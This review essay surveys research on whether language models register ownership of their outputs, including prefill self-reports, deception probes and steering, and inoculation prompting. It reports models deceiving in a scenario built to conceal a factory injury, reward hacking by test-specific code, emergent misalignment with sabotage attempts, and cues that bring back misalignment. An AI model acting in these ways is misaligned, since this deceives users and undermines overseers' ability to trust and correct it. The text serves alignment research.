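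Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, forced ten open models to begin replies they would normally have refused to give, then asked them Lindsey's question word for word, without any injection. On average, the models claimed to have meant 25.3 per cent of these replies. When Nguyen and colleagues disabled much of the refusal mechanism in six models, the difference between forced and natural replies almost disappeared. These models seem to disown a reply largely because they would refuse to give such content, so the test is weak evidence of whether they remember an intention. The wording also mattered, as three of the Qwen models almost always said no when asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, for forced and natural replies alike.

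In a related experiment, Lindsey told a model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that two large open models could also detect injections, and that neither reported one when there was none. But the models often named the wrong concept. About three quarters of the wrong guesses from one of them, Qwen, were "apple", whatever the injected concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify what it is.

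Even this ability may not be specific to internal changes. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often mistook these prompts for injections, even when their instructions explained the difference. Smaller models may not report injected states at all. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected pain, sadness and fear into models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models' reports identified the emotion almost no better than reports based on the text alone.

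These results weaken the case for introspection in general, but a simple detector of unusual activity does not explain the forced-word experiment. If the model relied on such a detector, an injection should make its state more unusual and lead it to call the word an accident more often. In Lindsey's experiment, injecting the matching concept made it do so less often. An explanation based on content, such as the changed meaning of the sentence, fits that result better.

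### Inserted text that goes unreported

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested recognition without altering activations. They used simple preferences, such as whether a model prefers independent or blockbuster games, because a model would have no reason to refuse such harmless content. For each model, they kept only the questions that it answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for one of the two options into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. Afterwards they asked the model whether all the assistant's text was its own.

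Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 per cent of the insertions that went against its preference, depending on their position. It never flagged unaltered text as not its own. With more explicit questions, it detected up to 95 per cent of insertions in its reasoning, so the lower figures partly reflect how explicitly Wang and colleagues asked. Only four of the models they tested did better than chance.

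Longer transcripts gave less consistent results. Claude Opus 4.5 could tell its own coding work from other models' but was close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 did better on chats than on coding. In some transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in the assistant's messages. Claude mentioned these tags as a clue, and removing them changed the results substantially. A model can therefore judge authorship correctly because of leftover formatting.

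Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the model went along with the inserted text or returned to its usual preference, which they call resistance. Claude Opus 4.5 often did one without the other:

| Where the inserted text was | Resisted it without reporting it | Reported it but went along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 25% | 11% |
| Start of the answer | 12% | 28% |
| Earlier turn | 28% | 4% |

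A model that reconsiders a question tends to reach its usual answer, whoever wrote the preceding words. This is a simpler explanation for why a model might resist inserted text without reporting it than a feeling that the words were foreign. Further tests by Wang and colleagues fit this explanation. Whether the model resisted depended mainly on how far the inserted text contradicted its preference, while a mismatch in style mainly affected whether it reported that the text was not its own.

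## Instructed and uninstructed behaviour in activations and in training

Participants in Caspar and colleagues' experiments pressed the same keys whether or not someone had told them which one to press, but they registered the result differently. Researchers can make a similar comparison with a language model by having it do the same thing with and without an instruction, then checking whether its activations differ. They can also train the model on instructed behaviour and see what it does later without the instruction.

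### Lying with and without an instruction

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, and the user then asked about it. In the instructed version, the system message contained an instruction to answer honestly, to deceive by fabrication (inventing something false) or to deceive by omission (leaving out something relevant).

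In the spontaneous version, the system message gave the model a reason to lie but no instruction about honesty. In one scenario, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a press has injured a worker, and reporting the injury would lead to heavy fines. The user asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. The model sometimes lied, and a second model separated the lies from the honest answers. Nobody told the model which answer to give, but the lies are self-initiated only in that sense, because the scenario clearly pushes the model towards lying.

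For each version, Luikham averaged the activations during deceptive answers and subtracted the average during honest ones. The result is a direction, which describes how the activations shift when the model deceives. The cosine measures how closely two directions, *a* and *b*, agree:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In one of the middle layers, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. So instructed and spontaneous deception are partly similar inside the model, but far from identical.

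The remaining difference is hard to read as a record of having been told to lie, because the instructed honest answers also followed an instruction, so the subtraction cancels any general trace of being told what to do. Such a trace would show up in the overall difference between the instructed and spontaneous examples. Luikham removed that difference from both directions, and the cosine between them increased. However, the overall difference can't serve as a measure of being instructed, because it also includes every other way the prompts differed. For example, only the instructed prompts began with definitions of several kinds of deception.

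### Why detection and steering favour different examples

Luikham then trained probes to detect one kind of deception, spontaneous or instructed, and tested them on the other. Probes trained on spontaneous deception were right 98 per cent of the time on instructed deception, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The best result for probes trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception was 89 per cent.

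The gap was much larger when the probes also had to identify the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed examples correctly identified only 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 per cent of spontaneous omissions, although they identified almost every honest answer. Probes trained on spontaneous examples identified every instructed fabrication and 92 per cent of instructed omissions.

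The wording of the prompts could explain this result. In the instructed examples, every prompt for a deceptive answer contains the word "deceptively", and every prompt for an honest one contains "honestly". A probe can therefore get a perfect score by detecting the trace of the instruction, and probes trained and tested on instructed examples did. The spontaneous examples have no such instruction, and their honest and deceptive answers follow similar temptations, so a probe has to use something that happens as the model answers. A probe trained on the last token of these prompts, before the answer began, was right only 53 per cent of the time.

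Luikham offers two other explanations. Spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also works in easier cases. Or the less reliable labels on the spontaneous examples may have kept the probes from relying on features found only in that dataset.

For steering, the advantage was partly reversed. Luikham added each direction to the model's activations as it answered, and GPT-4.1 mini rated the answers for deception from 0 to 100:

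| Prompt | Type of deception | No steering | Instructed direction added | Spontaneous direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reason to lie, no instruction | Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| A reason to lie, no instruction | Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Instruction to be honest | Fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Instruction to be honest | Omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

Subtracting a direction from the model's activations reduced deception. For fabrication, the instructed direction had a clearly larger effect than the spontaneous one. When the model was instructed to fabricate, subtracting the instructed direction lowered the score from 92.8 to 6.9, while subtracting the spontaneous direction lowered it only to 37.8. The results for omission were mixed, and the spontaneous direction had the larger effect when the model had a reason to lie but no instruction to do so.

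The wording may also explain this. The most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where the instructed examples differ mainly in the instructed behaviour. Adding the direction is therefore much like adding the words "answer deceptively" to the prompt, and post-training has taught the model to follow instructions. Luikham similarly suggests that instructed deception is more explicit in the activations, which would make its direction have a stronger effect.

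Both asymmetries could arise even if the model does not represent an instructed lie as less its own. A better test would use nearly identical prompts that all mention both honest and deceptive answers. The prompts would differ only in whether they tell the model which kind of answer to give or let it choose. If the activations still differed when the model gave the same answer, vocabulary would be a much weaker explanation. Luikham tested only one model, so others may show a different pattern.

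### Thinking about aquariums

Lindsey asked Claude models to copy out a sentence and told them either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", as they wrote. He measured how closely each model's activations matched the pattern for that word. The match was stronger when he told the model to think about the word, but the activations usually showed some trace of it even when he told the model not to.

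He then replaced the instruction with a condition: "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded." Claude Opus 4.1 produced very similar results. To test whether mentioning aquariums and a reward was enough to produce the effect, he also tried promising a reward if the user, rather than the model, thought about aquariums while the model wrote. With this and other control prompts, the difference between positive and negative versions was much smaller or absent. The effect therefore depended on the prompt giving the model itself a reason to think about the word.

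In Opus 4.1, the trace of aquariums faded by the final layer, so the model could represent them without becoming more likely to write about them. In the older Claude 3 models, the trace was still present in the final layer.

The experiment shows that an instruction and an incentive can lead to the same content in a model's activations. Lindsey measured only how strongly the model represented the word, so the activations may also encode why the model is thinking about aquariums. Both the instruction and the promise of a reward named the topic. A closer comparison with self-initiated action would let the model pick a word in one conversation and assign it the same word in another.

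### Instructed traits and learned traits

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, studied lasting traits, such as sycophancy, rather than single answers. They found directions for these traits by comparing a model's activations when it was instructed to show a trait with its activations when it was instructed to show the opposite. The same directions also tracked traits that a model had acquired through fine-tuning, without being instructed to show them.

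A model told to flatter and a model that has learned to flatter therefore share something internally. But these directions have the same limitation as Luikham's. Both sides of the comparison included instructions, so any general trace of being instructed would cancel out. The directions can show that a trait is present, but not where it came from.

In G. and Lindsey's prefill experiment, a dictated topic could stand in for one that the model had chosen. This suggests, though they do not draw the inference, that Llama's check for prefilled answers does not depend on who chose the topic. Llama might still record who chose it without using that information to judge whether someone had prefilled its answer.

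### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Training examples can teach a model more than its developers want. A set of programming solutions might teach it to write code but also to cheat, for example by returning the one answer a test checks for and failing on every other input. Such cheating is called reward hacking, because the model scores well without doing the task.

In 2025 two groups discovered that they were testing the same remedy, which they called inoculation prompting. It has four steps:

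1. Collect requests and responses that demonstrate a useful skill together with an unwanted behaviour.
2. Add a text to each request that asks for the unwanted behaviour, or otherwise leads the model to expect it, and leave the responses unchanged.
3. Fine-tune the model to give those responses to the altered requests.
4. Remove the added text and test the model on ordinary requests.

If the method works, the model keeps the skill but shows less of the unwanted behaviour than it would after ordinary fine-tuning on the same responses.

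Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this in four settings:

| Model | Training examples | Unwanted behaviour | One of the added texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B, base | Python problems | Code that passes only the visible test | "Your code should only work on the provided test case" |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Restaurant reviews rated 0 to 4 | Higher ratings for reviews that mention ambiance | "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" |
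| Gemma 2B Instruct | Maths problems with a solution proposed by the user | Agreeing with wrong solutions | "Behave as if the above solution is correct" |
| Qwen-2-7B, base | Persuasive but abusive replies on Reddit | Harassment | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post" |

In the programming setting, every training solution was a cheat, but models trained with two of the four inoculation texts still performed better than before training, probably because they also learned from these examples to follow instructions and write valid code. With the restaurant reviews, the best text prevented most of the loss in accuracy. With the maths problems, most of the texts that treated the user's solution as correct reduced agreement with wrong answers, though they usually lowered accuracy slightly. On the Reddit data, four of the five texts reduced harassment more than a safety instruction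 added only at test time did.

In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts told it to respond in Spanish, 75 per cent of its later answers were in all-capitals English, although it had seen no such answers in training. When the training prompts asked for capitals instead, 96 per cent were in Spanish with normal capitalisation. These tests included a request to be concise, and without it the figures were 35 and 100 per cent.

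Tan and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes harmful more generally. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may start to express hostility towards humans. They trained GPT-4.1 with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every example, then tested it without that prompt. This greatly reduced the general misalignment caused by training on insecure code and on reward hacking. It also reduced the misalignment that unexpectedly came from a harmless dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still wrote insecure code without being asked, so inoculation had limited the spread of the behaviour but had not removed it.

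### Whose behaviour the model learns from

Both studies used supervised fine-tuning, in which the responses need not be the model's own and the model never acts on the added instruction. In that respect, the model is more like the participant whose finger the experimenter pushes than the one who follows an order.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces the behaviour before training reinforces it. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) used this method. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned in other ways, including attempting sabotage. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment did not develop. This is a closer parallel to the experiments on orders, because the models produced the cheating themselves and only the framing changed.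 However, the prompts permitted cheating rather than ordering it, which left more of the choice to the model.

Wichers and colleagues describe a variation that would come closer to changing the record of who asked for the behaviour. A model would answer an ordinary request, then be trained on its answer as if the request had asked for the unwanted behaviour. They report that Azarbal and colleagues have already applied inoculation to reinforcement learning, using one prompt to generate answers and another to train on them.

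### Less to learn

Both groups suggest that inoculation works because it leaves the model with less to learn. Training reduces the surprise of each token in the response, *S* = −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. It raises the token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. Suppose a model gives the first word of a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary request, and 0.9 after an instruction to speak Spanish. The instruction lowers the word's surprise from 4.61 to 0.11 nats and 1 − *p* from 0.99 to 0.10, so training does much less to make the model speak Spanish in general. Capital letters are still surprising, so the model continues to learn to use them.

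Wichers and colleagues express the same idea at the level of behaviour. They assume that training makes the model match the responses as closely as possible when the instruction is present. The change in its behaviour when the instruction is absent is then

change = *k* · (*T** − *T*ₛ)

Here *T** is how strongly the training responses show the behaviour, *T*ₛ is how strongly the instruction brings it out before training, and *k* is how well the effect of training carries over to requests without the instruction.

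Suppose the responses score 80 out of 100 for flattery, and the original model scores 10 when it isn't asked to flatter. Ordinary training would raise the model's score to 80. If training instead includes an instruction that already raises the original model's score to 60, and *k* is 0.9, the model's score without the instruction rises by 0.9 · (80 − 60) = 18, to 28. If the instruction already raises the original model's score to 80, the score without it stays at 10.

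The formula predicts that a text which brings out more of the unwanted behaviour before training will protect better against it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, none of their instructions made the base version of Qwen cheat before training, so the formula predicts that they would have no effect, but some still protected it. The instructions may have made cheating more likely, but not likely enough to appear in the model's answers. Alternatively, the model may have learned to connect the instruction with cheating during training.

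In a separate test with GPT-4.1 mini, Wichers and colleagues estimated *k* for eight traits, such as playfulness and empathy, under four combinations of training responses and instructions. *k* was consistently close to 1, whereas it would be close to zero if the model had learned to show a trait only when the instruction was present. In this test, inoculation seems to have worked mainly by leaving the model less to learn, and what it did learn carried over to ordinary requests.

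In the same test, when the training responses were both playful and brief, asking for brevity during training meant that the model learned most of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. Inoculation failed when the responses were both empathetic and playful, because asking for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy. Playful responses tend to be empathetic too, so the instruction had already brought out some of the empathy that the researchers wanted to teach.

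### Crediting the instruction

Another explanation is closer to reduced ownership. Perhaps training on bad behaviour normally changes how a model represents the assistant's character, while an instruction provides a different cause for that behaviour. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that, in emergent misalignment, the instruction "explains away" the malice the model would otherwise infer from the examples.

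Bayes' rule shows how this could work. Suppose the initial probability that an assistant is malicious is 0.01. A malicious assistant writes insecure code 90 per cent of the time and a well-meaning one 1 per cent of the time. After one piece of insecure code, the probability of malice is

0.01 · 0.9 / (0.01 · 0.9 + 0.99 · 0.01) = 0.48

If an instruction makes a well-meaning assistant write insecure code 90 per cent of the time, just as a malicious one would, the code is no longer evidence of malice, and the probability that the assistant is malicious stays at 0.01. Similarly, in Wegner and Wheatley's theory of human agency, a visible outside cause weakens a person's inference that their own will produced the act.

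This explanation fits the results for requests with a legitimate purpose well. Betley and colleagues had found that training on insecure code did not make models broadly misaligned if the user in the training data asked for the code for teaching. Tan and colleagues confirmed that these models still wrote insecure code about as often as those trained without this stated purpose. The models had learned to write insecure code, apparently without the malicious character that usually came with it.

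Other results suggest that inoculation doesn't require an instruction. One of the most effective inoculation texts, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", describes a character rather than giving an order. If inoculation depended on attributing the behaviour to someone else's request, this text should have done little or made matters worse. It might still work by assigning the malice to a temporary role and leaving the default assistant unchanged. In that case, the important distinction is between two characters rather than between the model's choice and someone else's.

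Wichers and colleagues found the same pattern. For restaurant reviews, telling the model that reviews mentioning ambiance had higher ratings protected better than telling it to rate them higher. For maths problems, a note that the user's solution was correct worked, while an instruction to say that the user was correct worked poorly. In the programming setting, one of the best inoculation texts was an example of a cheating solution, with no request.

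Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of random numbers, then trained another copy of the model on the lists. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal 25 per cent of the time, up from about 10 per cent. Adding a text about loving owls during training prevented this increase, but so did a text about hating them. The text about hating owls can't have worked by accounting for the preference, because it described the opposite one. Tan and colleagues suspect that training had mainly made the word "owl" more prominent, so any mention of owls left the model less to learn.

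### Tying the behaviour to a cue

A third possibility is that the model learns to produce the behaviour whenever the added text is present, without learning anything about causes. A model can learn this kind of link even with a meaningless string of characters, which is how a backdoor works. The behaviour would then seem to disappear after training only because the added text had been removed.

This explanation is incomplete, because not every text that appears consistently in training works as a cue. Tan and colleagues tested different texts with insecure code. One effective text stated that the model's code often contained subtle errors. A placebo with very similar wording but no mention of errors did not protect the model, and neither did a meaningless string. Wichers and colleagues also found that unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid the programming language C#, worked much worse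 than requests to cheat.

In their most informative test, Tan and colleagues gave the cue its meaning in a separate stage of training. They first trained Qwen to answer in German when its prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it further on German answers, each preceded by "You are Alice". The model still answered in Spanish as Bob, so the cue had kept the German from spreading. When they skipped the first stage, the model answered in German as Bob too. The cue preceded every German answer in the further training in both cases, but it kept the German from spreading only if the model already associated Alice with German.

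So a cue has to make the behaviour more expected, which supports the explanation that there is less to learn. However, a similar experiment with Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect, and Tan and colleagues could not explain why.

### When the behaviour returns

The case for a learned link is stronger after training. Tan and colleagues found that the system prompt "You write secure code" could bring back misalignment in a model inoculated on insecure code, even though the training examples showed the opposite. In models trained on code requested for teaching, the prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" made a small fraction of answers misaligned. The original model showed no misalignment with that prompt, so the inoculated models were not just following an instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found further cases in which GPT-4.1, inoculated in the same way, gave misaligned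 answers under harmless system prompts.

A prompt about secure code brings the bad behaviour back, even though it contains no request for it. That should not happen if the model had attributed the behaviour to a request. A learned link between the original prompt and the behaviour explains the result better, provided the link can extend to prompts that resemble the original in some way.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, investigated what kind of resemblance matters. They trained two Qwen models on five sets of harmful advice, covering medicine, finance, extreme sports, law and security, with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every example. They then tried many other system prompts. For each one, they measured the cosine similarity between the activations just before the model answered and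 the average activations from the inoculated training examples.

The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 per cent of the time with the original malicious one. *Conditional misalignment* points out that this prompt is both the cue from training and an explicit request for malice, so the increase is hard to interpret on its own.

The comparison across prompts is more informative. Kwon and colleagues ranked the prompts by how much misalignment they caused, and compared this ranking with one based on similar activations and another based on similar wording. They did the same for models inoculated against writing in capitals. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings agreed perfectly:

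| Behaviour and model | Similar activations | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, Qwen 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, Qwen 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, Qwen 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, Qwen 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The cue therefore seems to be an internal state that different texts can produce, more than any particular text. This would help explain how a quite differently worded prompt could bring the behaviour back.

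Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that these are only correlations. Even without a link learned in training, a prompt that makes any model act maliciously would probably produce both malicious answers and activations similar to those for "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Researchers could test whether training added such a link by moving the activations towards the inoculated state in both the inoculated model and the original one, while keeping the prompt the same.

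The two remaining explanations can both be partly right. An inoculation text may reduce how much the model has to learn, and the model may show some of what it still learns only in states like those it was in during training. This mixture fits Wichers and colleagues' finding that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to produce the unwanted behaviour when a prompt asked for it, but not the other four.

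Neither explanation requires the model to record who asked for the behaviour. To test whether it does, researchers could inoculate two copies of a model with different texts that elicit the behaviour equally strongly before training. One text would be an order from the user, and the other would describe the behaviour as the model's own preference. If inoculation works only by leaving the model less to learn, both texts should protect equally well. If the order protects better, the source of the behaviour matters too.

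## Whether having a choice, or being the author, changes a model's later judgments

People often judge an act differently when it is their own, so an agent's later judgments can show ownership even if nobody asks who did what. The difference could arise because the agent authored the act or because the agent chose it. A speechwriter can write arguments for a minister that she did not choose, while a customer who buys a birthday card chooses a verse he did not write. Caspar and colleagues varied whether the act was chosen and kept its author the same. Most of the comparable experiments on language models vary the author instead, so they reveal little about the effect of being ordered to act.

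### Essays for and against Putin

In the induced-compliance procedure, social psychologists get a participant to write an essay against her own view and then ask for her opinion. The textbook result is that her opinion moves towards the essay, provided she thinks she agreed freely to write it. If someone ordered her to write it, she can attribute the essay to the order, and her opinion should not change. The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own view, which she can relieve by changing the view.

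Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried the procedure on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the first of two studies, the model wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and, as a control, 50 on the normal distribution. The researchers then announced an unrelated task, told the model to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions", and asked it to rate Putin's leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic record and his vision on seven-point scales. Each question went into a separate branch of the conversation so that one answer could not influence the next. The ratings moved strongly toward the position the essay had taken.

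The second study used 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions, and varied whether GPT-4o was given a choice about which kind of essay to write. In the choice conditions, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could "freely choose", but added that they already had more of one kind and would find the other more useful. In the no-choice conditions, they demanded one kind. In the table, a rating of 0 is the average over all conversations and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups.

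| Essay | Rating, no choice | Rating, choice | Shift from control, no choice (*d*) | Shift from control, choice (*d*) | Choice against no choice (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 | 2.01 | 2.75 | 0.98 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 | | | |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 | 1.37 | 1.83 | 0.25 |

Measured from the control ratings, having a choice increased the effect of both favourable and hostile essays by just under 0.3. Favourable essays raised the rating by 0.95 without a choice and 1.24 with one, while hostile essays lowered it by 0.81 and 1.09. Without this adjustment, choice seems to have mattered far more for the favourable essays, because the control ratings were also about 0.1 higher in the choice condition. This general rise enlarged the effect of choice for favourable essays and hid part of it for hostile ones.

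By the same subtraction, about three quarters of the shift occurred without any choice, where dissonance theory predicts little or no shift. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may have a simpler cause, which they call a context window effect. A favourable essay earlier in a conversation could make favourable words more likely later. The context window is the stretch of text that a model can take into account.

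They base their case for something more on the remaining quarter. They argue that a context window effect would be the same whether or not the prompt offered a choice, and they had predicted that offering one would not affect GPT-4o. Because it did, they conclude that the model has "some functional analog to the human sense of self", at least as a point of reference to which a choice can belong. They add that this is most likely a kind of mimicry and does not imply consciousness or free will.

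GPT-4o might also have written better essays when it had a choice, and the stronger arguments could then have shifted its later judgments more. To check this, Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin on four measures of quality and positivity. Controlling for these ratings hardly reduced the effect of choice. This rules out differences that Claude's ratings could capture, though perhaps not subtler ones, such as how much an essay hedged. Placing the same essay after both prompts would rule out any difference between essays.

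### What a free choice reveals about a writer

The argument is weak in claiming that a context window effect would not depend on choice. A model trained to continue text has to infer what the writer is like, and an essay written freely is better evidence of the writer's opinions than one the writer was told to write.

Suppose that 30 per cent of writers approve of Putin. If someone orders them all to write a favourable essay, they all write one, so the essay reveals nothing and the probability that its writer approves stays at 0.30. Now suppose the writers are free to choose. Those who approve write a favourable essay 90 per cent of the time, and those who disapprove do so 30 per cent of the time, because of the hint that it would be more useful. The probability that the writer of a favourable essay approves of Putin is then

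0.3 · 0.9 / (0.3 · 0.9 + 0.7 · 0.3) = 0.56

A model that had learned this about writers in general would rate Putin more highly after an essay it freely chose to write than after one it was ordered to write. It would need to represent the assistant as a character with opinions, but it would treat that character like any other writer.

This explanation is compatible with part of Lehr and colleagues' account. One theory they review, self-perception theory, holds that people also learn their own attitudes by examining what they have done. If that is right, a person and a model could make the same inference, and the disagreement would be about whether to call the model's version a self. But if knowing how writers behave is enough to produce the effect of choice, that effect does not show that the model has a self.

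The study also did not measure ownership directly. It measured GPT-4o's opinion of Putin and did not ask how far the model regarded the essay as its own. The result is consistent with reduced ownership under orders, since the essays the model was ordered to write had less influence on its later opinion. This interpretation would have been more convincing if the model had also rated its ownership of those essays lower, much as ratings of responsibility supported the binding results in Caspar and colleagues' experiment.

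### Whether the author matters

The published version of the study calls the effect cognitive dissonance. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) dispute both words in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objecting that "the context window is a fact, not a rival hypothesis". They argue that everything a language model does can be traced to the text in its context window, including its reaction to the words "freely choose", so it makes no sense to treat context window effects and selfhood as competing explanations. They also point out that apparently irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's answers in extreme and unintuitive ways. Lehr and colleagues had seen a mild case of this in pilot tests, where GPT-4o's style of response, including how harshly it rated Putin, varied from day to day and from one account to another.

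Cummins and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's ratings of Putin followed the slant of the essay regardless of who had written it. Dissonance requires acting against one's own view, so a shift that also occurs with another author's essay looks like a general sensitivity to the content of the prompt.

In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance, and that they were therefore wrongly accused of treating it as a person. They also present new data that they say invalidate the evidence against them.

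That evidence concerns authorship, but the claim to selfhood depended on choice. If essays by other writers move the ratings just as much, the large shift without a choice has an ordinary explanation, which Lehr and colleagues had already partly accepted. The additional 0.3 that came with a choice would still need explaining. If new data showed that GPT-4o's own essays move its ratings more, that would establish an effect of authorship but wouldn't explain why offering a choice increased the shift. The general point about prompts weakens the choice result more, because the choice and no-choice prompts differed in wording as well as in the freedom they offered. Both studies also used a single topic, a much-discussed politician, so they cannot show whether the effect extends to other topics.

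### The same experiment with people

Lehr and colleagues rely on decades of dissonance research when they compare GPT-4o with people. The largest test of that research came out in 2024. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) discuss its results in *When Replication Fails*, having first reported them with David Vaidis as lead author. Researchers in 39 laboratories recruited 4,898 people for a version of a 1983 experiment that had used 30 participants, ten in each condition. Some participants had a high degree of choice about whether to write an essay against their own view, some had a low degree of choice, and others wrote a neutral essay.

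Choice made no significant difference to people's attitudes afterwards. In both choice conditions, people who had argued for the position ended up less negative towards it than people who had written the neutral essay. Lehr and colleagues treat the effect of choice as a sign of selfhood, but that effect did not replicate in people.

Defenders of dissonance theory have questioned whether the low-choice participants really lacked a choice. On average, these participants rated their freedom at the midpoint of the scale, which Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones argued was enough to produce dissonance. Others suggested that modern consent forms, which stress that taking part is voluntary, make it hard to remove the feeling of choice. Sleegers and colleagues reply that the two groups did differ in how free they felt. They also found nine earlier studies whose low-choice participants reported even more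 freedom than theirs did, and whose authors still counted the results as support for the theory.

A reanalysis of the data found that people who felt freer while writing against their view changed their attitudes more. Sleegers and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, because people with a strong opinion may feel less free when asked to argue against it and also be less likely to give it up. They doubt that the essay procedure is reliable, partly because most of the earlier studies were small and almost none were preregistered, but they do not claim to have refuted dissonance theory.

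GPT-4o clearly showed the textbook effect of choice, while thousands of people did not, possibly because the researchers could deny the model a choice more bluntly than ethics rules allow with volunteers. If so, people under a real order might still respond much as the model did.

The other possibility is that the model learned the effect from descriptions of people, without acquiring whatever produces their behaviour. Its training data presumably included many accounts of dissonance experiments, and far more ordinary writing in which people stand by what they freely chose. Lehr and colleagues argue that language must be enough to pass the effect on to a model. The replication raises the possibility that what the model learned about people is false, or at least exaggerated. If the model did learn the effect from descriptions, a strong effect is weak evidence that it shares a human mechanism,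 and the evidence is weaker the less reliably people show the effect.

The claim that the effects are larger in GPT-4o than in people also needs care. Cohen's *d* divides the difference in average ratings by their spread, and repeated answers from one model to one prompt probably vary much less than the opinions of different people. For the favourable essays, choice raised the rating by 0.40 and the spread was also 0.40, which gives a *d* of about 1. With a spread of 1, the same rise would give a *d* of 0.4.

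### Holding to an earlier answer

The dispute over the essays left open whether authorship matters. Simpler tasks with a right answer give a clearer view, because a model's judgments can be compared with an ideal reasoner's. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a given city, then asked again after showing them advice from a second model with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 per cent. The researchers invented the second model, so they could make its advice agree with the first answer, disagree with it or be neutral. The first answer stayed visible in the conversation in half of the conditions and was replaced with "xx" in the others.

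Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of cases when it could not see the first one and in 13.1 per cent when it could. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the model switched 85.0 per cent of the time with the answer hidden and 39.2 per cent with it visible. With the answer visible and no advice, it never switched. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep their first answers when they could see them.

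In people, this is called choice-supportive bias, the tendency to favour an option because one has chosen it. It is a bias because the earlier answer contains no new information. An ideal reasoner who believed an answer had a 70 per cent chance of being right would still believe that after being reminded that they gave it. Gemma's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden and there was no advice. When the answer was visible, its confidence was on average 0.21 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

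This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own guess as if someone better informed had made it. Kumaran and colleagues similarly suggest that a model treats a visible answer as a substitute for the evidence that produced it.

They tested two simpler explanations. The first was that the model copied whatever answer it saw. They had it choose the even one of two numbers, a task it always got right, and then replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the wrong answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent when the visible answer was its own. The second explanation was that text in the conversation outweighed knowledge stored in the model's weights. They invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that all the information was in the conversation. The model still changed its answer less often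 when that answer was visible (17.2 per cent of cases) than when it was hidden (33.2 per cent).

In the most relevant control, the researchers told the model that the first answer had come from another language model of similar size. The bias disappeared. The model changed the answer 33.2 per cent of the time when it was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference.

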